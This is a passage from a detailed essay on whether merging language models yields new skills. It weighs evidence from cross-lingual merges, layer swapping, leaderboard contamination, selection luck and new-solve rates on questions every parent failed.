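Suppose two parents are merged with a weight of one half each. On half of the questions, a·g − b is 3 for the first parent and −1 for the second, and on the other half the values are swapped. Each parent then has a 95% chance of answering correctly on the questions that suit it and a 27% chance on the rest, so it scores about 61%. The merge has a value of 1 on every question, so it scores 73%. It beats both parents by 12 points, even though on every question one of the parents has a better chance than the merge. Whenever the weights are positive and add up to 1, the merge's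 chance on a question lies between its parents' chances.

This assumption is only a model of merging, but it predicts fairly well. On five standard tests, estimates that used it were closer to merged models' real scores than estimates from versions of the method that ignored the parents. Mencattini and colleagues accept that abilities don't always combine so simply, since some merged models do worse than their parents. They rely on the assumption only for merges that improve.

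They also repeated the Sakana experiment in three other languages, merging an English mathematics model with a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for each language and again requiring answers in the target language. The merges beat both parents by 10 to 20% on translated GSM8K questions, while standard recipes without a search often did worse than the parents. To check that the search was not just exploiting a small set of questions, they merged the Italian model with itself and found no gain. But if merging releases a hidden skill, that skill is in the mathematics model, not the Italian one, so the useful control would be to run the search on the mathematics model alone. They also do not compare their merges with training on the combined data.

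Another of their merges combined Italian, English, German and Dutch models. On ARC, a test of school science questions, it beat each parent in that parent's own language. Scores rose from 50% to 69% in Dutch, 61% to 72% in German, 61% to 69% in Italian and 75% to 79% in English. Mencattini and colleagues call this "genuine cross-lingual synergy". But the merge's scores in Dutch, German and Italian were still below the English parent's 75% in English. Most of the gain could therefore come from knowledge the English parent already had, now available in other languages, though that would not explain the smaller gain in English.

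### Swapping the layers that handle language

If language and mathematics skills occupy different parts of a model, a merge could join them by taking the part for each skill from the parent that learned it best. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems to make one kind of parent, and on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with no mathematics, to make the other. Each training set had 30,000 to 40,000 examples.

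Bandarkar and colleagues then looked at which weights had changed. Language training had mostly changed the first and last few of the 32 layers, while mathematics training had barely changed the first half of the model. Resetting the first five and last two layers of the mathematics parents to their original values did not harm their mathematics. Those layers could therefore come from the language parent, and the standard recipe replaces most of them, averaging the two parents' layers at the joins. To explain the result, they suggest that models trained mainly on English do much of their reasoning in a form close to English, and that the outer layers translate into and out of it.

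They kept the three best versions of each parent, which gave nine pairs to merge per language. The table shows average scores on the same 250 problems translated into each language, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language parents | Mathematics parents | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
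| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The merges scored about three points higher than whichever kind of parent did better in Swahili and Telugu, but scored lower than that parent in Bengali and Japanese. English mathematics training alone had already raised the Japanese score by nine points. When the base model can already handle a language well enough, a parent trained on that language has little skill to add to the merge.

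For Swahili, Bandarkar and colleagues also trained a model on the two datasets together. Its three best runs averaged 32.1, about the same as the merges, which averaged 32.4, or 32.8 with the best choice of layers. They argue that merging can reach higher scores, because the best merge scored 37.2 and the best joint run 32.8. But this compares the best of nine merges with the best of three joint runs, and the difference is 11 problems, or about one standard error. The worst merge also scored lower than the worst joint run.

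A larger follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025), does find a small advantage for layer swapping. It used four models from different developers and covered Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The untrained models averaged 19.0. Mathematics training alone raised this to 19.6, language training alone to 20.3, and training on a mix of both datasets to 20.4. Layer swapping reached 21.5. The advantage over mixed training is statistically significant but amounts to fewer than three problems in 250.

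The advantage also doesn't seem to require a new skill. Bandarkar and Peng trained another set of models in a single run that alternated between the two datasets, updating the outer layers on the language data and the middle layers on the mathematics. These averaged 21.0, so keeping the two kinds of learning apart gives about half of the merge's lead over mixed training. The untrained models scored 78.4 on the English versions of the problems, so they mostly lacked the language. Layer swapping joined the two skills very incompletely, closing only a few points of a gap of nearly sixty.

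### Parents that differ only in language

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, matched their parent models more closely. They translated about 500,000 English examples, mostly mathematics and code, into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. They then trained a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on roughly ten billion tokens in each language. The parents therefore learned from nearly the same problems and differed mainly in the language they reasoned in.

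The researchers then replaced ten middle layers of each non-English parent with the same layers from the English parent (eight for Chinese, because replacing ten made the model drift into English). The merged models still reasoned in the target language. The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding, with questions asked in the target language. The last column shows scores for a model trained to reason in English about questions in that language, which the researchers treat as the goal.

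| Language | Native-language parent | English parent | Merged model | Trained to reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 66.5 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 38.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The merge closed 89% of the gap between the native-language parent and that mark in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. In Spanish it slightly exceeded the mark. The researchers chose which layers to swap using French scores, so the French figure may be a little high, but they used the same layers in German, Spanish and Swahili.

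When Lasbordes and colleagues gave the French model the German or Chinese parent's middle layers instead of the English parent's, the improvement disappeared. If swapping helped simply by mixing two separately trained models, the German layers should have helped too, so the English parent must have had something the others lacked. This is probably because Qwen3 saw so much English in pretraining that its middle layers learned to reason better in that language.

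These scores had no rule about the language of the answer, so the English parent received full credit even though it reasoned in English about French questions. The merged models beat the better parent in each language by only 0.4 to 2.1 points. They led in all five comparisons, but these leads are far smaller than the 22 points in the Sakana study. Part of the difference must be that Qwen3 is a much stronger model with less room to improve, and part may be the missing rule. Lasbordes and colleagues did not train a model on two languages' data together, so they can't say whether the merge would have beaten it.

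### A reasoning model that learned to answer in Thai

The parents of a merged Thai model show most directly how a scoring rule could create an apparent leap in skill. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2025) describes merging Typhoon2, a Thai model with 70 billion weights, with a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Both descend from Meta's Llama 3. The DeepSeek parent solved 78.7% of 500 harder mathematics problems in Thai, compared with 60.9% for Typhoon2. But it replied to general instructions in Thai with acceptable Thai only 19% of the time.

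If Pipatanakul and colleagues had accepted only solutions in Thai, and the 19% rate also held for mathematics, the DeepSeek parent's score would have dropped from 78.7% to about 15%. The finished merge solved 83.5% of the problems and replied in acceptable Thai 96% of the time, so it would have scored about 80%. The two models would then appear 65 points apart instead of five.

The finished model kept most of what each parent did well. It averaged 66.9 on six mathematics and coding tests, against 66.3 for the DeepSeek parent, and 83.4 on tests of language and instruction-following, against 86.2 for Typhoon2. Across all measures it averaged 76.5, compared with 67.8 and 54.0 for the parents. That average exaggerates the gain over Typhoon2 because it includes how often a model writes out its thoughts before answering, which Typhoon2 never did.

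As in the other studies, the last layers largely determine the merged model's output language. An early version of the merge, which gave the DeepSeek parent a 75% share throughout, produced acceptable Thai 59.8% of the time. When the researchers gradually reduced that share over the last third of the layers, the figure rose to 87.6%. Reasoning stayed about the same except on a 30-problem competition test, where the Thai score fell from 50% to 40%.

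Before the final merge, Pipatanakul and colleagues fine-tuned Typhoon2 on about 24,000 examples, most of them English reasoning problems. Merging alone, without this step, produced a model that averaged 63.9, below the DeepSeek parent. The fine-tuned Typhoon2 averaged 59.0 without the merge, so the examples had not taught it to reason nearly as well as the DeepSeek parent. A test of elicitation needed to train the DeepSeek parent instead, because it could already reason about Thai problems, but the researchers did not try training it lightly to reply in Thai. They also did not compare the merge with training on everything the parents had learned from, which for the DeepSeek parent alone was 800,000 examples.

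### The limit set by the parents, and the first view's reply

If merging only joins or releases skills, a merged model should do no better in the target language than its reasoning parent does in the language it knows best. The averages reported in these studies fit that limit. The Sakana merge scores 52.0 in Japanese, below WizardMath's 83.2 in English. The best Swahili merge reaches 37.2, while the mathematics parents average 66.2 in English. None of the Qwen3 merges beats the English parent's 77.0 on English versions of the tests, and the Thai merge's 83.5 is below the DeepSeek parent's 88.4 on the same problems in English. If merging created much new mathematical skill, some of these models should have beaten their parents' English scores.

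Someone who holds the first view can accept all of this and still call a working combination a new skill. A Japanese pupil with both Shisa Gamma and WizardMath on a laptop could not get reliable help with mathematics from either, but often could from the merged model. Merging also doesn't guarantee a working combination. One standard recipe applied to that merge's three parents did worse than all of them, and the direct merge of the two Thai study parents was worse than one of them. People also count combinations as skills. Interpreting, for example, takes more than knowing two languages, because someone who knows both may not be able to move between them quickly.

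This is good evidence against the claim that merging achieves nothing, and it supports the claim that a merge can solve problems its parents fail, at least under the test conditions. It doesn't support the stronger claim that no fair attempt could have drawn the ability out of a parent, because brief training brought WizardMath most of the way to the merge's score.

The disagreement is partly about what to call a skill, but it also matters in practice. If merging only joins or releases skills the parents already had, testing each parent thoroughly, in every language and format, would show roughly how well a merge could do. The Setsubun problem is a difficult case for this view, because Shisa Gamma and WizardMath each failed it alone and the merge got it right.

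## The view that the gains come from contaminated tests and picked winners

The first two views give different explanations for a merged model's extra ability, but sceptics doubt that there is any. They argue that many merges score well because test questions leaked into their parents' training data, and that people mostly hear about the merges that happened to score highest. Much of the evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where merges took over the top places in 2023 and 2024.

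### Merges reach the top of the leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the leaderboard in 2023 to compare models on the same questions under identical conditions. Anyone could submit a model, and the company ran the tests. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the leaderboard used four tests at an early stage. It later used six: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score.

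The test questions and answers were public, so they could easily end up in training data. In December 2023 a user, HDiffusion (2023), reported in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA, and listed ten entries in the leaderboard's top 20 that seemed to be affected. Two turned out to rely on a cleaned copy of the data. The other eight were one model trained on Nectar and seven apparent descendants. One line of descent ran from that model to a merge called trinity-v1, then to go-bruins-v2.1.1, and then to GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B, whose makers could have built it without using Nectar themselves.

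Nathan Habib of Hugging Face ran a contamination detector on the models, found that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA, and said the company would flag them. How much the leak raised their scores is less clear. Phil337, a hobbyist in the discussion, guessed from private testing that the true average of go-bruins-v2.1.1 was about 66 instead of 75. A model can still be good when its score is much too high. Other users said go-bruins-v2.1.1 was the best small model they had tried for dialogue or humour, and Phil337's own favourite, trinity-v1, was also contaminated.

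Some models suspected of contamination were never flagged. Rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* describes one of them, Marcoroni-7B-v3, a further fine-tune of an earlier merge. Users suspected it of GSM8K contamination, and one noted that it scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the merge it came from. By the time it disappeared from Hugging Face, other people had used it in many merges. The evidence was circumstantial, and HDiffusion warned against treating contamination as proven.

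One of its descendants was Beagle14-7B, made by Maxime Labonne, whose tutorials had taught many people to merge models. Labonne replied that all these models should be flagged, "including mine of course", and began to rebuild from cleaner parents, but he thought that the merges of the time performed better than uncontaminated models. The developer fblgit, whose own models were under suspicion, added that a few leaked GSM8K problems would not raise an ARC score by two points. That's a fair objection to blaming every gain on one leak, although other leaks could have affected ARC.

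MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every seven-billion-parameter model with a higher leaderboard average than Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Most of the examples were merges containing Turdus or Garrulus, and the developer of Turdus had described it as "a less contaminated version". NeuralBeagle14-7B was also suspect because it descended from Marcoroni-7B-v3.

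### Hiding the merges

People who trained models were unhappy when merged models overtook theirs. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 complained that someone would soon merge any carefully fine-tuned model with others and take first place. Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face declined to create a separate leaderboard because some merges were of high quality, but the company introduced a "merge" tag. In *Merge tags for MoE models*, staff announced a filter that hid tagged merges by default.

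This annoyed gate369, whose merges had reached first place several times. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 argued that hiding merges along with flagged and deleted models made an honest technique look disreputable. Hugging Face answered that nobody could reconstruct what had gone into many merges. By then there were merges of merges of deleted models, and after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning they "often have academic results that do not translate well to actual use".

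The tag was voluntary, so the filter could not catch every merge. fblgit later found models that were described as merges but listed as non-merges on the leaderboard (*merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*). Any count of merges based on those listings would be too low.

### Automerger

In early 2024 Labonne automated the hobbyists' method with a program called Automerger. It drew two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them with fixed settings, using SLERP 40% of the time and DARE-TIES 60% of the time, according to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*. A merge that scored well could enter the top 20 and become a parent itself, so the program kept merging models that did well on the same six tests.

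Akiba and colleagues observed that most hobbyist merges were optimised for the narrow set of tasks on the leaderboard. Such merges may overfit the leaderboard, meaning that they do better on its particular questions than on the skills those questions are supposed to measure. In April 2024, YamshadowExperiment28-7B, a model made by Automerger, ranked first among models of its size on the leaderboard. One of its two parents was also made by Automerger. On the model's page, *YamshadowExperiment28-7B*, Labonne (2024) told people to use it with caution because its rank was "likely a sign of overfitting the benchmarks".

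Labonne gave reasons for the warning about the model's rank in *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*. The model failed several mathematical and reasoning problems, sometimes printed stray formatting text, and came only ninth among Automerger's models on a different set of tests. But it beat all of Labonne's earlier models and several much larger ones on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding that was not part of the leaderboard. Overfitting to the leaderboard doesn't explain that result. These results support Labonne's warning, but they don't show that the model had gained nothing.

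Among 110 of Automerger's merges, kosti found that those with higher TruthfulQA scores tended to score lower on the other three groups of tests. This would make sense if TruthfulQA, whose prompts had leaked, no longer measured general quality. But fine-tuning a model to be careful about popular falsehoods could also lower its scores on other tests. And many of the merges shared parents, so they amount to far fewer than 110 independent observations.

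### The harder version of 2024

Hugging Face replaced all six tests in June 2024. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* that the old tests had become too easy, some contained errors, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA had appeared in fine-tuning data. They also reported that some leading models had gone through more than 20 steps of merging and fine-tuning, and that several had become contaminated by accident. Choosing parents for their scores on certain tests seemed to raise the merge's scores on those tests without making it better in practice, though they said this needed more research.

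The new tests were harder to leak or guess. They included GPQA, a set of expert science questions with restricted access, and MuSR, a set of long puzzles generated by a program. The others were a tougher version of MMLU, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and tests of difficult competition mathematics and exact instruction-following. The company also rescaled the scores so random guessing earned zero.

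Some models moved by as many as 59 places in the new ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* lists Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct first, with an average of 43.02, and Meta's Llama 3 70B second, with 36.67. Some models with high GSM8K scores now scored almost nothing on the competition mathematics. Most merges were absent because Hugging Face had begun with a hand-picked list of models, mostly from well-known developers, and the merges were still waiting to be tested. Their absence therefore does not show that they did badly on the fresh questions.

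Merges did return to the top of the leaderboard. In mid-2024, dnhkng made one by repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, without training or changing any weights. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* reports that dnhkng chose the layers using difficult mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, neither of which was part of the leaderboard. In October 2024 the top model was dfurman's *CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1* (2024), which came from the same line and was fine-tuned on a further 1,500 examples. Another high scorer, MaziyarPanahi's *calme-3.2-instruct-78b*, averaged 52.02. It was Qwen2.5-72B merged with itself and then fine-tuned, so its score can't be attributed to merging alone.

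These merges are unusual because each began with copies of one model, so they don't support the view that skills from different parents combine into new ones. They do show that a model built by layer stacking could do well on newer and better protected tests, which counts against the claim that the old merges' success was all due to contamination.

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. In a post, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a list of more specialised rankings. Hugging Face now lists it among its archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated.

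### How leaked questions can lift a merge above its parents

Contamination raises a model's score, but that alone doesn't explain why a merged model would score higher than its contaminated parents. The simplest explanation is that the parents were trained on different tests.

Suppose two parents would each score 65 on all six of the leaderboard's tests without contamination. One has memorised enough of TruthfulQA to score 77 on it, and the other has done the same with GSM8K. The extra 12 points on one test raise each parent's average to 67. If their merge keeps three quarters of each gain, it scores 74 on both leaked tests and 65 on the other four. Its average is then 68, higher than either parent's, although it has not become better at anything. In this example, a merge beats both parents whenever it keeps more than half of each parent's memorised gain.

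The same can happen within one test if the parents memorised different questions. If two parents can each solve 60% of a test without memorisation, and each has memorised a different tenth of it, each would score about 64%, because they would have solved 60% of the memorised questions anyway. A merge that retained both tenths would score about 68%. It would beat both parents, but every leaked answer it gave would be one that a parent could also give. Comparing the merge with the pooled parent score would expose this.

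Some people in the leaderboard discussions had reached a similar theory. Phil337 suggested in gate369's thread that most models contain a little contamination and that merging adds it together. Merging the best-scoring models would then efficiently collect leaked answers, even if everyone acted in good faith.

An automated search over mixing weights can make the effect of contamination worse. Suppose one parent truly solves 50% of a kind of problem but has memorised 40% of the questions that the search uses for scoring. It will get those right, plus half of the rest, and score 70%. A better parent that truly solves 60% and has memorised nothing will score lower. The search will therefore tend to favour the contaminated parent, and its best candidate may do badly on new questions. Akiba and colleagues avoided GSM8K's training questions for this reason. They searched on test-set questions instead,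 which were safer but could still have been contaminated. Still, the search gave all three parents similar weights, which one would not expect if it had found a parent that had memorised the answers.

### The best of a thousand

The selection effect needs no leak at all. A model that truly solves 75% of some kind of problem won't score exactly 75% on every test of it, because some tests happen to contain more of the questions it can do. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error is

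√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,319) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points.

Suppose someone makes 1,000 merges, each with a true accuracy of 75% and independent sampling error. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best merge should score about 78.9%, which is 3.9 points above its true accuracy. On new questions, it would score about 75%.

Related merges don't have independent luck, however. Two merges of the same parents with slightly different settings will get mostly the same questions right and wrong. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the expected luck of the winner becomes

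3.24 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

because the part of the luck that all the merges share raises or lowers them together, and choosing between them can't exploit it. A correlation of 0.75 halves the effect. The table gives the average number of points that luck adds to the best merge's score.

| Merges tried | 1,319 questions, true accuracy 75%, independent | The same, correlation 0.75 | 250 questions, true accuracy 50%, independent |
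|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

The last column is relevant to the Japanese mathematics model. Akiba and colleagues chose their merge on separate questions, so this kind of luck should not have raised its test score. Even if they had picked the best of 1,000 unrelated merges on the 250 test questions, luck would have added only about ten points, too little to explain the model's 22-point lead.

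This view can easily explain small differences on a leaderboard. If all six tests were as noisy as GSM8K, the standard error of the average would be about half a point, and the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models would seem about 1.6 points better than it was. According to Phil337, some people were posting new versions of a model within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. Differences that small are almost no evidence of which model is better. Anyone who enters the best of many variants benefits from the same luck, whether or not the variants are merges. Reiter (2025) complains that big developers game even the better-designed leaderboards.

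Repeated merging can also let luck build up over generations. The leaderboard's questions didn't change, and a merge resembles its parents, so a merge of two models that happened to suit those questions will probably suit them too. If people then choose the luckiest merges as the next parents, scores can keep rising while performance on new questions stays flat. Automerger's method was open to this problem, which would produce the pattern that Fourrier and colleagues described even if no parent had ever seen a test question.

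### Fresh questions and forgotten answers

One way to measure contamination is to compare models' scores on an old test with their scores on a new one that closely matches it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K using GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people were paid to write in the same style. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it.

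Several model families, including Mistral's, did worse on the new problems across almost all sizes. This matters for merging because many of the leaderboard's merges, and the parents of the Japanese mathematics model, descend from Mistral 7B. But even the most affected models could solve many of the new problems, so memorisation had inflated their scores but did not fully explain them. GSM1k compares each model's scores on old and new questions, but testing the sceptics' claim about merging would also require checking whether a merge's lead over its parents shrinks on the new ones.

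Models can also benefit from practising a kind of test without seeing its questions. Base models trained after November 2023 score about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones with the same pretraining compute. When researchers fine-tuned all the models on the test task, both gaps fell to half a point. The newer models apparently led because they had already practised these kinds of questions.

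A merged model's lead over its parents might have a similar explanation, if it inherits more useful training than any one parent received. Giving the merged model and its parents the same extra training and comparing them again would test this. Akiba and colleagues trained the parents on Japanese problems, which reduced the merged model's lead from 22 points to 8.8. They did not train the merged model in the same way, so the size of its lead after equal extra training is unknown.

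The theory that merging collects leaked answers also depends on whether a merged model retains what only one parent memorised. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) investigated this in *Fuse to Forget*, which aimed to remove private information and social biases from models. They fine-tuned language models on partly overlapping data, averaged the models' weights, and measured how much of the training text the merged model retained. Knowledge the parents shared generally became stronger, but the merged model usually lost what only one of them knew.

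This result counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which one parent supplies the TruthfulQA answers and another the GSM8K answers, because an averaged model would tend to lose both. The result may not apply as well to recipes that add the parents' changes together at closer to full strength, since these dilute each parent less. Many parents on the leaderboard also had the same leaked data in their ancestry. If merging strengthens shared knowledge, two parents that had each half-learned the same test answers could produce a merge that reproduced them more accurately than either parent. The family trees that users pieced together from Nectar and Marcoroni-7B-v3 show the shared ancestry this would require, but they don't show that the merges' extra points came from leaked questions.

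### Contamination that parent and merge share

Defenders of merging can fairly reply that contamination in a merge's ancestry doesn't by itself explain why the merge scores higher than its parents. If both parents and the merge have memorised the same 50 test answers, each gets 50 undeserved points, and removing those questions would leave the merge ahead by the same number of questions. A sceptic has to explain why the merge benefited more from contamination than its parents did.

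A merged model could outscore its parents without gaining a new skill if the parents had seen different test questions, if merging strengthened memories they shared, or if the merge was the luckiest of many. The first explanation predicts no gain on questions that every parent failed. The second predicts that the merged model's lead will shrink on fresh questions, and the third that it will shrink on any new questions, leaked or not. Showing that an ancestor once trained on TruthfulQA prompts doesn't test any of these predictions.

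The model with seven repeated layers had the same weights as its only parent, so it was trained on exactly the same data. Its maker had not used the leaderboard's tests to choose the layers. Contamination could explain its gain only if running some layers twice helped it recall leaked answers, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

### Memorised English solutions and the Japanese test

For the Japanese mathematics model, the most important way a merge could benefit more than its parents from the same leak is by translating memorised solutions. A mathematics parent that had memorised the English solutions to some of the GSM8K questions behind MGSM-JA might still fail the Japanese versions, because it didn't recognise the question or because it answered in English. A merge that understood Japanese better could match the question to the memorised solution and write it in Japanese. Its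 score would rise, and it would seem to reason in Japanese when it was partly translating from memory.

This would be a version of the second view in which merging releases memorized test answers. The defenders' reply doesn't cover this case, because the parent and the merge share the contamination but only the merge can use it.

There is no direct evidence that this happened. Training on GSM8K's training questions would teach a model the style of the problems, and perhaps some near-duplicates, but not the 250 solutions. WizardMath's 83.2 on the English test could be accurate or at least partly inflated.

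The gain is also probably too large for memorisation to explain all of it. Subtracting eight points, roughly the worst drop on GSM1k, from the merge's score of 52.0 leaves 44.0, which is still 14 points above Abel's uncorrected 30.0. This comparison is rough because GSM1k is in English and the merge might be able to use leaked answers that its parents had memorised but couldn't use. But inheriting what the parents had memorised was not enough for a high score, since the untuned TIES merge had the same three parents and scored only 4.4.

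The two worked problems also suggest that contamination does not explain the gains. WizardMath solved the three-box problem in English, but the merged model got it wrong in Japanese, so whatever allowed WizardMath to solve it, whether memorisation or reasoning, did not carry over. The Setsubun problem depends on a Japanese custom and is very unlikely to be a translation from GSM8K, so a memorised English solution would not explain why the merged model answered it correctly.

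The merges that Mencattini and colleagues made in other languages can't settle whether contamination explains the gain, because they also used translated GSM8K questions. The layer-swapping experiments can't settle it either, because they used the same 250 problems. A better test would be to translate GSM1k into Japanese and run the merge and its parents on it. If the merge's lead stayed near 22 points, remembered solutions could not explain it.

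## Whether merges solve questions that every parent failed, beyond chance

Leaked answers that only one parent memorised can raise a merge's score, but they can't help it with questions that every parent gets wrong, so those questions are the best place to look for a new skill. Akiba and colleagues gave examples of a merge solving such questions, taken from a short stretch of problems they had picked out. Several later studies count these successes over whole tests and report rates from about 2% to more than 50%.

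These rates need a baseline, because a set of questions that every parent failed includes some they missed through bad luck. Any model that answers the same questions again will get some of them right, even if it knows no more than the parents did. This is the selection effect in reverse, because people select questions for low scores instead of models for high ones.

### A swarm of ten experts

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Swarms*, report the highest rates. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, on ten different sets of instructions to make ten experts, then added random blends of pairs until they had a swarm of 20. Their search treats each model's weights as a position and gives the model a velocity, which is the direction in which its weights will change next:

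new velocity = a × old velocity + b × (own best − position) + c × (swarm's best − position) − d × (swarm's worst − position)

The search draws a, b, c and d partly at random and rescales the result. "Best" and "worst" refer to scores on 200 questions from the target test. Feng and colleagues ran between 200 and 1,000 searches with different settings, each lasting up to 50 rounds, and kept the best model. Every step only adds and subtracts the experts' weights, so the result is still a merge, although an expert's share can be negative.

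The best merged models did well on separate test questions. On GSM8K the merge scored 45.9, compared with 23.7 for the best expert and 27.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 questions. That is a large gain, but the ten experts, none of which scored above 23.7, could easily have answered 45.9% of the questions correctly between them.

Feng and colleagues looked for new skills by counting how many of the questions that every expert had failed were solved by at least one model after the search. The rates on four datasets ranged from 36.0% to 53.5% and averaged 44.8%. The researchers conclude that the search surfaced new skills and solved previously "impossible" problems.

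But this is not the new-solve rate of a merged model, because a success by any model in the final swarm counts. If k models guess independently on a question with m options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one guess is right rises to 44% with two independent guesses, 58% with three, and 94% with ten. The models in a swarm end up close together, so they will often give the same answer instead of guessing independently. Even so, if ten models varied only as much as two or three independent guessers, that would be enough to produce the reported rates on a four-option test.

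How much guessing matters depends on the dataset. MMLU and HellaSwag, two of the nine datasets in the study, have four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has up to ten. GSM8K asks for a number, so a rate of 40% there would be hard to explain by guessing. An average over four datasets can't measure new skill without a separate guessing baseline for each.

Two other findings from the study suggest that the experts already had much of the ability before the search. The model that finished best had started in the bottom half of the swarm in 56.9% of searches, and Feng and colleagues say that the search activates the "implicit expertise" of weak models. They also had Google's Gemini slightly reword questions in ten ways, and the models' answers varied much less with the wording after the search than before it. Some of the experts' original failures may therefore have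 been due to the particular wording.

### Merging followed by random noise

In *Model Merging to Evolution*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the new-solve rate of a single final model, which is the right quantity. Their method, MERGEvolve, first merges ten experts fine-tuned from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, favouring the experts that do better on 200 questions from the target test. Then, in each of ten rounds, it makes ten copies of the merged model with small random changes to the weights, scores them on the same 200 questions, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well.

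The table compares the final model's new-solve rates with the success rate of a fresh guess. DROP contains questions about a passage that require steps such as counting or subtraction, and MATH contains competition problems. The last column is an upper limit calculated from the best expert's score. On MATH, for example, the best expert solved 14.3% of 1,000 questions, so there are at most 857 that all ten experts failed, and 2.26% of 857 is about 19.

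| Test | Answer format | New-solve rate (%) | Fresh guess (%) | Newly solved questions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder set) | Four options | 13.95 | 25 | 59 |
| MMLU | Four options | 9.46 | 25 | 44 |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to ten options | 7.81 | about 10 | 57 |
| DROP | Free answer | 6.32 | low | 44 |
| MATH | Free answer | 2.26 | low | 19 |

All three multiple-choice rates are below the rate expected from random guessing, so they can't support the claim that MERGEvolve creates capabilities absent from the experts.

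A merged model can score below chance overall on questions that every parent failed and still have learned to answer a few of them. The chance baseline assumes random guessing, but a merged model inherits its parents' tendencies. Questions that ten related models all get wrong often have a tempting wrong option, and a merge of those models will usually choose it too.

It helps to split the rate in two:

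new-solve rate = share of answers that changed × share of changed answers that are right

Suppose every expert chose the same wrong option on a four-option question. If the merge switches to one of the other three at random, it will be right a third of the time. Random switching on 42% of the questions would then give the 13.95% on ARC. Switching on only 20% of them and being right in 70% of those cases would give about the same rate, but it would be good evidence of a real improvement. Telling these possibilities apart requires a count of changed answers, which the published rates don't provide.

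DROP and MATH are more informative because a guess is rarely right, although a DROP answer may be one of a few numbers in the passage and a MATH answer may be a small whole number. The 2.26% on MATH is low enough for lucky guesses to matter. The 6.32% on DROP is harder to explain by luck, and it is the best evidence in the study that the final model can do something new.

Merging alone can't explain this result, though. Wang and colleagues also tested a weighted average of the experts without noise, and rounds of noise without merging, starting from the best expert.

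| Test | Best expert | Weighted average, no noise | Best expert, then noise | Merge, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 30.40 | 22.60 | 29.80 | 37.00 |
| MATH | 14.30 | 13.10 | 12.90 | 15.45 |

On both tests, the weighted average did worse than the best expert, and the lead appeared only when noise was added after a merge. That lead is about three standard errors on DROP and less than one on MATH. As with M2N2, selecting noise by correct answers amounts to training, so the newly solved DROP questions came from a merged model that had then been trained a little. The merge does seem to have been a better starting point for that training than any single expert.

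The comparison leaves out the original Gemma 2 2B, so some of the "new" solves could be questions that it could already answer before fine-tuning made the experts worse. The merged model may also have been very close to the original. The paper lists a coefficient of 0.00001 for scaling the experts' changes, although its theory assumes ten, the number of experts. If the small value applied to the merge as printed, the merged model would have been almost identical to the original, but the value may apply only to the noise rounds.

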